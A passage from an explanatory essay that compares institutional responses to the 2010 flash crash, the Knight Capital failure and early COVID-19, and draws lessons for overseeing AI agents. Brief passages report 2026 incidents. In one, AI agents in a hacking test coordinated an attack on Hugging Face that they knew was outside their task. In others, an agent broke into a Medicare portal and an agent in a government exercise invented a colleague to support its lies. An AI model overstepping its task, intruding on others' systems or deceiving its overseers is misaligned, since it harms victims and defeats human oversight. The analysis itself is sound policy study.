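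High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They avoid large holdings, so they soon sold again, often to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

The fund company's program counted all this trading as volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume sells 900 in the next. If other programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, although no new long-term buyer has appeared. This sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts with a method that also considered price and time.

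By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

There was a second crisis in individual shares. Many firms' programs shut down or stopped offering to buy because prices had moved outside the patterns they were built for. Some dealers left only stub quotes, which are offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that nobody expects to be used. If nothing else was left, an order to sell at the best available price would be filled at a stub quote. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, the SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), described a share that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again.

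That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 level. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many other trades at very low prices stood. An investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price, for example, would not have got the shares back.

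### Five seconds and five months

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, had designed the pause to interrupt chain reactions of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. A fall can trigger these orders, and the resulting sales push the price down further and trigger more. If the next trades in such a chain would take the price outside a set range, CME's system stops matching orders for a few seconds but keeps accepting new ones. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the Senate that just before the pause, the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts, and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell had briefly widened to 26 times its normal size.

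The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. It worked quickly because CME had decided in advance what would trigger it and what it would do. The trigger was a price, which the exchange's computers already had, so they didn't need information about who was selling or why. The E-mini also traded only on CME, so the pause stopped all trading in it.

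Shares had no equivalent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling stocks, but other exchanges did not, so orders could go to them instead. The crash reached its lowest point after 2:30 p.m., when the market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall, required a 20% drop in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. Earlier in the day it required 10%. By Schapiro's figures, the Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest, too little to meet either threshold. This was level 3 naivety, because regulators had the right kind of defence but had set it for a slower crash. CME Group (2010) urged them to require brief pauses like its own in every market.

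Investigators of the crash had a much harder task. More than 17 million trades in listed shares had taken place between 2 and 3 p.m., and each exchange kept its own records in its own way. Five days after the crash, Schapiro could not name a cause or definitely rule out a typing error. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) after 12 days and completed their main report after 147. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC said the analysis had taken dozens of its staff four months.

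Machine speed was only part of the reason for the delay. Schapiro pointed out that investigators had also needed several months to identify the main elements of the October 1987 crash, when people did most of the trading by hand. The busiest day they studied then involved about 600 million New York-listed shares, compared with 10.3 billion on 6 May 2010. The 2010 investigators handled far more trading in roughly the same time, but still far too slowly to help anyone during a crash.

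### The dispute over causes

According to the agencies, a very large automated sale hit the market when traders were nervous and buyers were few, and other trading programs reacted in ways that made the fall worse. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

CME objected to the emphasis on the fund company, which was its customer. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and that the company had sold more than half of them while the price was rising. The agencies' figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. But 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes was still a lot to sell in a market that was losing buyers.

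High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the exchange's record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including the account behind each trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading volume and size of holdings, and classed 16 as high-frequency traders. They concluded that these 16 had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the later journal version, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues stressed that how high-frequency traders traded did not change when prices fell.

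The two findings are compatible. Traders who buy and sell within seconds do little harm while there are other buyers, but if the others leave, these traders pass the same contracts around at falling prices. A supervisor watching these 16 accounts for unusual behaviour would therefore have seen little to report. But the finding applies only to futures, and the data covered completed trades, which reveal little about withdrawn orders.

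Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, had placed many orders of that kind. Prosecutors charged him in February 2015, almost five years after the crash. *The US Attorney CFTC and Navinder Sarao* (2016), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that he admitted placing large orders to give a false impression of interest in the E-mini, an offence called spoofing. A large order to sell makes other traders expect a fall, so the spoofer can buy at a lower price and cancel the false order before anyone accepts it. Fortune (2016) reported that Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and agreed to pay $12.9 million.

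Prosecutors said Navinder Sarao had contributed to the instability that led to the crash. He was still spoofing that afternoon, but according to the CFTC's complaint he switched off his main spoofing program at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), using more complete order data, thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

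On this evidence Sarao was at most a minor cause, but the agencies' 2010 report had not mentioned him. Regulators approved the first new defence without waiting for a complete explanation, almost four months before they finished the report. That defence would have worked the same way whichever account was right.

### Four new defences

The table measures adaptation lags from 6 May 2010 to the date on which each defence began to operate.

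| Defence | First proposed | Approved | Began to operate | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers | May 2010 | 10 June 2010 | From 11 June 2010 | 36 days |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | 3 November 2010 | 14 July 2011, for most of the rule | 434 days |
| Limit up-limit down bands | April 2011 | 31 May 2012 | From 8 April 2013 | 1,068 days |
| Consolidated audit trail | May 2010 | 11 July 2012 | June 2020, when large brokers began reporting | About 3,700 days |

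The single-stock circuit breakers paused trading in a stock for five minutes on every exchange if its price had moved 10% or more in the previous five minutes. They first covered only S&P 500 stocks, and the SEC (2010) approved them as a six-month trial so that the exchanges could adjust them. The process took only five weeks, partly because the exchanges already knew how to pause trading and mainly had to agree on a common trigger.

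The market access rule applies earlier, before an order reaches an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers' programs trade directly under the broker's identifier without checking the orders. The SEC (2010) required brokers to run automatic checks that block orders that look mistaken or exceed a credit limit. According to the footnotes of an article on Mondaq, the SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash, so the crash did not inspire the rule, though it probably hastened it.

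Limit up-limit down replaced the single-stock circuit breakers, which reacted only after a share had traded at a bad price. The new system prevents trades outside a moving band. For a large company, the band is usually 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) gave 4 February 2013 as the planned start, but the exchanges missed that date by two months.

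Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and made it apply until 3:25 p.m. On 6 May 2010 the index was down about 8.6% at its lowest, so the new rule would have stopped trading.

The consolidated audit trail is a database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in American shares and share options, with the broker responsible for each. It lets investigators reconstruct a crash without merging the records of many exchanges, though it cannot stop one. SEC staff began work on it in 2009, the year before the flash crash. When the SEC (2012) adopted the rule requiring the database, it expected most brokers to start reporting within two years after it approved the exchanges' detailed plan, but it did not approve that plan until November 2016. Reporting then started late, and the database took roughly a hundred times as long to put in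 place as the first circuit breakers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, one of the largest American share dealers, began flooding the market with orders. A technician had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a program the firm had stopped using years earlier, and the new system's instructions reactivated it. The old program didn't register when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. It survived only with an emergency investment and soon merged with another company.

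The circuit breakers were designed to catch another flash crash. They did little to stop Knight's error, because they reacted only to price changes of at least 10% and most of the stocks moved by less. They also did not apply in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when the fault began.

The market access rule had been in force for a year, and it required the kind of automatic limit that would have blocked Knight's orders. The SEC later found that Knight had a tool to track its holdings but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading, so people had to watch it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly.

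Knight showed level 3 naivety, since the law required the right defence but the firm had built it too weakly. In October 2013 Knight's successor agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given every other dealer a strong reason to check its software.

### When the halts added to the disorder

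The new bands failed in a different way on Monday 24 August 2015. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, American investors rushed to sell when the market opened, and many New York stocks opened late. The limit up-limit down system halted trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 securities. About four in five of the halts affected exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share.

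An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because trading firms profit from any gap. If the fund becomes too cheap, they buy it and sell those shares. They could not do this safely while some of the shares had not started trading or were halted. Many firms withdrew, and the funds fell much further than the shares they held. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 dropped about 26% at its lowest, while the index fell only about 5%.

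The bands then got in the way of the recovery. When a fund reopened at too low a price, the system calculated its new band from that price, so returning buyers soon pushed the price to the top of the band and trading halted again. For example, if a fund worth $50 reopened at $35, a 10% band would stop it at $38.50, still far below its value. Some funds were halted several times before their prices recovered.

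The trading halts were meant to limit disorder but added to it, which is level 4 naivety. They did not start the fall, and without them some investors might have sold at even worse prices. But the designers had treated each security separately, even though traders priced many securities using the prices of others. The exchanges later agreed on a common procedure for reopening a halted security, which gives buyers and sellers more time to find a price. It took effect in November 2017, more than two years after the failure.

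The revised market-wide breaker worked better in March 2020, when it stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days and the market reopened in an orderly way each time. The falls that triggered it came mainly from news about the pandemic, so they tested the halt but gave little evidence of how well it would work against a runaway program. In June 2024 the bands caused trouble again when a software update produced faulty ones for some New York stocks, and shares in Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost 99% of their value. The exchange cancelled the bad trades and returned to the older software.

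Markets adapted to each of these failures, but usually only after it had happened. No crash since 2010 has sent the shares of hundreds of ordinary companies to a penny. That is fair evidence that the price bands and the ban on stub quotes work, but weaker evidence that regulators can anticipate the next kind of fault.

### The audit trail under review

The audit trail now records the trading it was designed to record, but its future is uncertain. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of paying for it. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) explains that the court left the system intact. Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) raised the possibility that the SEC would scrap the audit trail as too burdensome.

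The database's projected annual cost had exceeded $248 million before savings cut the 2025 forecast to about $196 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. Brokers dislike paying for it, and critics object to the government collecting so much information about investors. The SEC has since adopted a temporary arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange and the two brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

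In April 2026 the SEC asked the public to comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail's purpose, cost, security and effect on privacy (Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) lists the questions). The SEC is also considering funding and running the database itself. No such change is expected before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Weighs Direct Funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

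Sixteen years after the flash crash, regulators are still deciding how complete a record of trading they want. A complete record costs money every day and is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, whereas a circuit breaker costs little when markets are calm. Proposals for similar logging of AI agents are likely to face the same arguments.

### What markets had that the internet lacks

Regulators could act within weeks in 2010 partly because they had authority over everyone whose cooperation they needed. Two federal agencies shared the work, but the SEC alone supervised every American stock exchange. Four days after the crash, Schapiro met the heads of six markets in Washington, and they agreed on the outline of a common response. No official could do the same for the internet, where companies in many countries run the websites, networks and AI models. The alliance against the Conficker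 worm came closest, and it depended on volunteers and goodwill.

The damage from the flash crash was also obvious. Share prices are public and widely watched, and a computer can compare a price with the one from five minutes earlier. When an agent uses a valid key to read a file, no such number changes. The Medicare portal worked normally after the break-in, so an automatic pause would have needed some other trigger.

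The trading records were scattered, but they existed because the law required exchanges and brokers to keep them. Website owners mostly decide for themselves what to log, and many would have deleted their logs before a five-month investigation ended.

Exchanges could also halt trading and then undo much of the harm. A five-minute halt treats every investor alike, and an exchange can cancel trades made at a penny a share. Website owners can shut down only their own sites, and an agent can move on to another, much as orders moved from the New York Stock Exchange to faster exchanges in 2010. Once a private file has been copied, nobody can reverse that. Prevention therefore matters more online than it did in the markets, and a three-year wait for better defences, like the wait for the price bands, would be damaging if AI agents change every few months.

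The market access rule is easier to apply to AI agents. It requires a broker to check orders before they leave its systems, and the broker is already legally responsible for trading under its identifier, even when a customer's program sends the orders. A company that hosts an AI model could check an agent's actions before they reach anyone else's server. A rule requiring this would miss open-weight models that people run on their own machines, but would cover most of the test agents behind the known intrusions of 2026.

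An AI developer's own test environment has nearly all the conditions that helped the markets. One company owns the machines, keeps the transcripts and can stop every run. OpenAI could have stopped the hacking test on 27 June 2026, but its staff let it continue. In the flash crash, CME's computers stopped trading in the E-mini without human approval, because CME had decided before the market opened when they should do so.

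## The early COVID-19 response

CME's trading pause worked in 2010 because the exchange had planned for the kind of price drop that occurred. In January 2020 many governments also had emergency plans, but they had written them for a different disease. Scientists identified the new virus within days, so COVID-19 is a good case for separating recognition of a threat from the response to it.

### From first report to lockdown

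The table counts days from the first public report, by the health authority in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

| Date | Event | Days since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan reports 27 cases of pneumonia with an unknown cause | 0 |
| 9 January 2020 | China announces that it has found a new coronavirus | 9 |
| 11 January | Researchers in Shanghai and Sydney publish the virus's genome | 11 |
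| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people | 20 |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 16 March | The UK government advises people to avoid contact with others | 76 |
| 23 March | The UK government orders people to stay at home | 83 |

Laboratories moved fastest. On 13 January 2020, the WHO published a test developed by a group in Berlin, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine. Public officials were slower to accept that people could catch the virus from each other. On 14 January, the WHO was still repeating Chinese investigators' statement that they had found no clear evidence of this. Hallett (2024), who chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, points out in *Module 1 report* that governments have little incentive to report an outbreak because doing so can damage their trade and reputation.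 An AI developer deciding whether to tell a victim about a break-in has a similar incentive to stay quiet.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, an international group of experts, reviewed the early weeks in *COVID-19* (2021). Common Dreams (2021) reports that the Panel thought the WHO should have declared the emergency on 22 January. But it was more puzzled by the weak response to the declaration. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the Panel asking why the declaration "did not spur more action", and calling February 2020 "a lost month". When the WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, it knew of only 98 cases outside China, in 18 countries. A declaration does not oblige governments to restrict anything, and many waited to see what would happen.

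According to Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, all four of the UK's governments already knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. Yet Ireland (2025) reports in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, and that the committee did not meet during the February school holiday. Scientific advisers had recognised the threat, but ministers were not yet treating it as urgent.

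### A plan for influenza

Britain's only plan for a pandemic was an influenza strategy from 2011. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that means 837,500 deaths. They thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or on arrival, so they planned to cope with the deaths rather than prevent them.

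Officials expected containment to fail, so they had little reason to pay for mass testing or thousands of contact tracers, and without those, containment does fail. On 12 March 2020, when demand for tests exceeded supply, Britain stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital.

A separate British programme did plan to contain dangerous infections. Health officials had set it up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and they routinely tested, traced and isolated people exposed to such diseases. But they had designed it for small numbers of people, and its specialist centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in all. Neither plan suited COVID-19, and Hallett received no adequate explanation of why nobody had linked them.

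Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that preparing for influenza was a much smaller mistake than failing to plan to stop a pandemic at all. His argument is good, though it does not excuse him, because he had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018. COVID-19 spreads widely through people without symptoms, as influenza does, whereas SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003, did not. Planning for a coronavirus would therefore not have been enough, because a plan copied from SARS might have relied on checking travellers for fever, which misses infected people who feel well.

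Hallett accepts that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. Influenza was the largest pandemic risk that anyone could predict. But she faults the planners for never working out which measures would be proportionate to diseases of different severity. When the virus arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who gave evidence, called lockdown an "ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time".

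A government can therefore identify a threat within days and still respond with the wrong plan, which is level 2 naivety. Replacing the plan can take much longer than abandoning it. The 2011 strategy was still officially unchanged when Hallett published her report in July 2024, more than four years after the first British cases.

### What the exercises rehearsed

British officials had practised for outbreaks many times. The largest recent exercise, Cygnus, involved more than 950 people from government, health services and prisons over three days in October 2016. They rehearsed four COBRA meetings for an imaginary influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The exercise began in the seventh week of the outbreak, so it could test how hospitals and mortuaries would cope but not whether anyone could stop the disease early.

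A smaller exercise that February, called Alice, came much closer to what happened in 2020. The imagined disease was MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), another coronavirus, which spreads less easily than COVID-19 but kills about a third of the people known to have caught it. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 cases with 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people in 2015 and agreed on 12 actions. These included a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. Hallett found that nobody was assigned to carry out the actions, and the health department never completed the South Korean paper or the quarantine plan.

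On 17 December 2019, South Korean experts happened to rehearse a response to hypothetical cases of an unidentified pneumonia in a family that had returned from China, Reuters reported in March 2020. They worked out how to find the cause and develop a test, and used the method a few weeks later.

### Tests for people who had travelled

Early testing rules reflected the same mistake. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, at first reserved tests mainly for people with symptoms who had recently been in the affected part of China or near a known case. This made sense while tests were scarce and nearly all infections were in China. But a patient who had caught the virus locally from an unidentified case did not qualify, so the rules hid the first sign of local spread.

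Suppose 100 people in a city have the virus, and ten of them have a link to travel. If doctors test only those ten, they find at most ten cases, all linked to travel. The results appear to confirm that the virus is not spreading in the city, so officials see no reason to widen the testing rule.

In February 2020 a woman in northern California became seriously ill without having travelled or met a known COVID-19 patient. Her doctors asked for a test when she arrived at a hospital in Sacramento on 19 February, but she did not meet the CDC's testing criteria, and they did not get a positive result until 26 February. The CDC widened its criteria the next day. In Seattle, researchers who had been collecting nose swabs for an influenza study wanted to check them for the new virus, but Sheri Fink and Mike Baker reported in the New York Times that officials refused permission. The researchers tested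 the swabs anyway on 25 February and quickly found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled recently.

The narrow criteria were only part of the American problem. The CDC had sent out faulty test kits early that month. The emergency declaration also required laboratories to get special authorisation before using their own tests. This rule was meant to ensure that tests were reliable, but it left the country with too few of them. The government relaxed the rule on 29 February. This part of the response was level 4 naivety.

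Britain also looked for the virus in the wrong travellers. Louis du Plessis and colleagues (2021) compared virus genomes and found that people had brought the virus into the country more than 1,000 separate times in early 2020, mostly from Spain, France and Italy. Because testing was limited, ministers did not see how far it had spread, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than ministers' estimates.

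### Droplets, surfaces and air

In early 2020, health agencies told the public to wash their hands, clean surfaces and keep a metre or two apart. They gave this advice because they believed the virus travelled mainly in large droplets, which fall to the ground close to the person who coughs them out. If much of it travels in finer particles instead, these can float for hours and build up in a closed room. People across the room are then at risk, and opening a window or wearing a well-fitting filter mask helps more than cleaning surfaces.

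On 28 March 2020, the WHO posted a message that stated as fact that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Eighteen days earlier, 61 members of a choir in Washington state had met for a two-and-a-half-hour practice. One had cold-like symptoms. Within days, 53 of them had confirmed or probable COVID-19, and two later died. One person is unlikely to have sprayed droplets directly on that many others, although the singers also sat close together and shared snacks, which may have helped spread the virus.

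In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health agencies to take airborne spread seriously. John Conly and other infection specialists objected that a person with COVID-19 infected two or three others on average, whereas a person with measles, a classic airborne disease, infects a dozen or more. But the COVID-19 average concealed wide variation, because most people infected nobody or very few, and a few infected dozens, usually indoors. In 2021, the WHO changed its guidance to include spread through the air beyond close range.

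The habit of attributing infections to droplets dates from the early 20th century, according to Jose-Luis Jimenez and colleagues (2022). Public health experts had rejected the old belief that bad air caused disease, and they became wary of any claim that infections travelled through the air. Hospitals were also short of filter masks in 2020, which was a practical reason for caution about calling the virus airborne. That shortage was a reason to ration masks, but it had no bearing on whether people should open windows. The advice to keep a distance was partly right, because distance reduced infections by either route, but much of the effort spent disinfecting shopping and playgrounds was probably wasted.

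### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan had one of the worst SARS outbreaks outside mainland China in 2003, and a Taipei hospital handled its part of the outbreak badly. Legislators then strengthened the law on communicable diseases so that a central command could direct several ministries, and the government opened a permanent headquarters for the command in 2004. In the early hours of 31 December 2019, a Taiwanese health official read a warning about Wuhan on an internet forum. Inspectors began boarding flights from the city that day.

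C. Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook (2020) counted at least 124 measures that Taiwan took in about five weeks. Officials linked health insurance records to immigration records, so a doctor could see whether a patient had been abroad. They also retested people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza, and found one case of COVID-19 among 113. The American testing criteria would have excluded many of these patients.

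South Korea changed its laws after a traveller brought MERS home in 2015 and started an outbreak in hospitals that killed 38 people. The government had at first refused to name the hospitals. Legislators required it to publish where infected people had been, and allowed contact tracers to use phone locations and card payments. Regulators also gained a way to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, with four known cases in the country, officials asked manufacturers to produce a test, and they approved the first one eight days later. But neighbours could sometimes identify patients from the published routes and speculate about their private lives.

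The table gives official death counts through the end of June 2020, except for England, where the figure is an estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues (2021). Countries counted deaths differently, so only the large differences matter. The last column gives each country's rank in the Global Health Security Index of October 2019, which scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics.

| Place | Main earlier encounter | Deaths by end of June 2020 | Deaths per million people | Rank in 2019 |
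|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS | 7 | 0.3 | Not ranked |
| Australia | Little | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| New Zealand | Little | 22 | 4 | 35 |
| South Korea | MERS | 282 | 5 | 9 |
| Canada | SARS | About 8,600 | About 225 | 5 |
| United States | Little | About 127,000 | About 385 | 1 |
| England | Little | About 48,600 | About 860 | 2 (UK) |

Taiwan had recorded 447 cases by then and South Korea about 12,800.

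### Experience or geography

Several witnesses told Hallett that Britain would have benefited from studying East Asia's response to SARS and MERS. She noted that East Asian officials had believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. That belief is the best argument for the value of experience, because it explains why the two East Asian governments, unlike Britain, prepared to contain a virus rather than endure it.

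The obvious objection is that Australia and New Zealand had about as few deaths per person as South Korea, though neither had suffered a serious outbreak of SARS or MERS. Both are remote islands that closed their borders in March 2020. Taiwan is also an island, and South Korea is effectively one because almost nobody crosses its land border. In Canada, SARS killed 44 people, mostly around Toronto, and an official commission published detailed lessons. But Canada also shares a very long border with the United States, and it did far worse in 2020 than the other four countries.

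Being an island was not enough either. Britain is an island, but it did not require most arriving travellers to isolate until June 2020. Geography made a closed border more effective, but a government still had to close it, and governments that had dealt with SARS or MERS were more prepared to act early and had the staff and laboratories to do so. The comparison supports the idea that experience helps. It does not show that experience is necessary, since New Zealand managed without it, or that a country will remember an earlier outbreak well enough to use what it learned.

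Taiwan and South Korea had many more deaths in later waves, but their death rates remained far below Britain's. By the end of 2022 Taiwan had recorded about 15,000 deaths and South Korea about 32,000, or a little over 600 per million people in each. Britain's total passed 225,000 by June 2023, more than 3,300 per million. The two Asian governments had delayed most infections until after people could be vaccinated. The benefit of that delay depended heavily on vaccinating the people most at risk. Hong Kong had also learned from SARS and kept deaths very low for two years, but many of its oldest residents remained unvaccinated, and about 9,000 people died in a few months of 2022.

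Institutions can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. The influenza pandemic of 2009 was so mild that Britain left many of its stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment almost unused. Hallett concluded that the mild pandemic had given the country's governments a false sense of security.

### The index that ranked America first

British officials had reasons to think they were ready for a pandemic. A deputy chief medical officer told the public early in the pandemic that the UK was an "international exemplar" in preparedness, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. The Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world, behind the United States.

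Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index with early results in wealthy countries and found that it did not predict how well they responded. Australia and Thailand, ranked fourth and sixth, did well in the first wave, so the ranking was not simply the reverse of how countries performed.

One explanation is that the index mostly measured what a country had, such as laboratories, laws and written plans, and could not measure whether its leaders would use them. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) examined 177 countries and found no association between standard preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. This may be because people who trust the authorities are more willing to follow advice, but trusting societies differ from others in many ways, so the study could not show that trust was the cause.

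Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) think the early comparisons were partly unfair to the index. Poorly prepared countries tend to leave many deaths uncounted, and they often have young populations, who are less likely to die of COVID-19. After correcting for both, the researchers found that higher-scoring countries generally had fewer excess deaths. One of them, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to lead the index, so she had an interest in the answer, but the corrections are reasonable. Even with these corrections, the United States did badly despite having the best score. In a separate paper about why, Nuzzo and Ledesma pointed to weaknesses that the index had recorded but the overall rank had hidden, including poor access to health care.

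An organisation that scores well on a checklist for AI agents could be in the same position. It may have the right monitoring software but nobody willing to shut down a profitable service.

### The cost of a week

On 20 November 2025, the British inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions. Hallett summarised the response as "too little, too late". She found that ministers had no choice but to impose a lockdown by 23 March 2020, but only because they had failed to act earlier. If they had introduced the voluntary measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

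Her most quoted finding, in the summary of her report, was that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. A week could matter so much because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double once in the week before restrictions begin, imposing the same restrictions a week earlier would roughly halve the outbreak that follows.

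In February 2026, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the summary's wording overstated how certain the result was (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Knock and colleagues, who had produced the result, estimated 15,900 to 38,400 deaths under an earlier lockdown, compared with 48,600 under the actual one. Even if every assumption in their model was right, an earlier lockdown could therefore have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

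The regulator also found that the model had described a different scenario. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who gave the inquiry this evidence, confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown forward by a week. The 23,000 figure is therefore an estimate of what would have happened if Britain had advised people to avoid contact on 9 March and ordered them to stay at home on 16 March. Connah, the inquiry's secretary, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" had been too definitive, but maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

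The difference matters because some statisticians think the voluntary measures were responsible for much of the fall in infections. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) note that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April 2020. Deaths from COVID-19 typically came about three weeks after infection, which would put the peak in fatal infections slightly before the lockdown. Knock and colleagues disagree, since in their model only the lockdown brought the epidemic under control. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) goes further than Wood, Wit and colleagues, citing a review that found lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. But that review excluded studies comparing early with late lockdowns, so it provides little evidence about the effect of delay. Either way, the case for acting earlier is stronger than the case for any particular estimate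 of lives saved, or for the claim that only a compulsory lockdown could have saved them.

By the autumn, ministers had more tests, better data and months of warning about a second wave, so they could no longer blame surprise. Hallett called their repetition of the same mistakes "inexcusable". Scotland avoided a national lockdown by imposing strict local measures quickly. In England, ministers tried weaker restrictions first and then ordered a second lockdown on 5 November. Some of the delay in February may therefore have had less to do with the novelty of the virus than with ministers' reluctance to do large, certain damage before the harm from the virus was visible.

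## Science fiction and what people expect a dangerous AI to look like

Before 2020, British pandemic planners focused on influenza, and they were badly prepared for a coronavirus. People's picture of a dangerous AI could mislead them in the same way. Few people outside technology companies had dealt with an AI agent before 2026, and many knew dangerous machines only from films and novels. Fiction has given them some practice with an unfamiliar threat if its picture is roughly right. If the picture is false, they might overlook a real dangerous agent because it doesn't resemble the fictional ones, which would be level 1 naivety.

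### Robots, masterminds and revolts

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held four workshops on stories about AI with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018. More than 150 people took part, including computer scientists, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) summarises their discussions and does not claim to be a systematic review.

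The participants noted that fictional AI usually has a human body, partly because film and television need actors. The plot is often a rebellion. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers destroy their masters. The *Terminator* films and the series *Westworld* retell that story. Conflict holds an audience's attention, and studios like to finance films that resemble earlier successes.

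| | Stock figure | Intrusions of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A humanoid robot | Software that victims could see only in logs and messages |
| Number | One hostile mind, such as Skynet in *The Terminator* | About 1,200 agents in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, but a single agent at the Medicare portal |
| Aim | To rule or destroy humanity | To pass a hacking test, or to answer a question about medical spending |
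| Timing | A sudden revolt that everyone notices | Weeks of smaller violations that staff tolerated, or a break-in that the victim missed |

Some details of the intrusions do resemble the films. The agents at Hugging Face coordinated an attack that they recognised was outside their task, and the agent in the British government's hacking exercise invented a colleague to support its lies.

Fiction also has better models of a dangerous AI than its most famous ones. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on a worldwide machine that has no body, and it fails. Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) comes closest to the Hugging Face attack. The apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to stop it. When he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water.

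### What people say they fear

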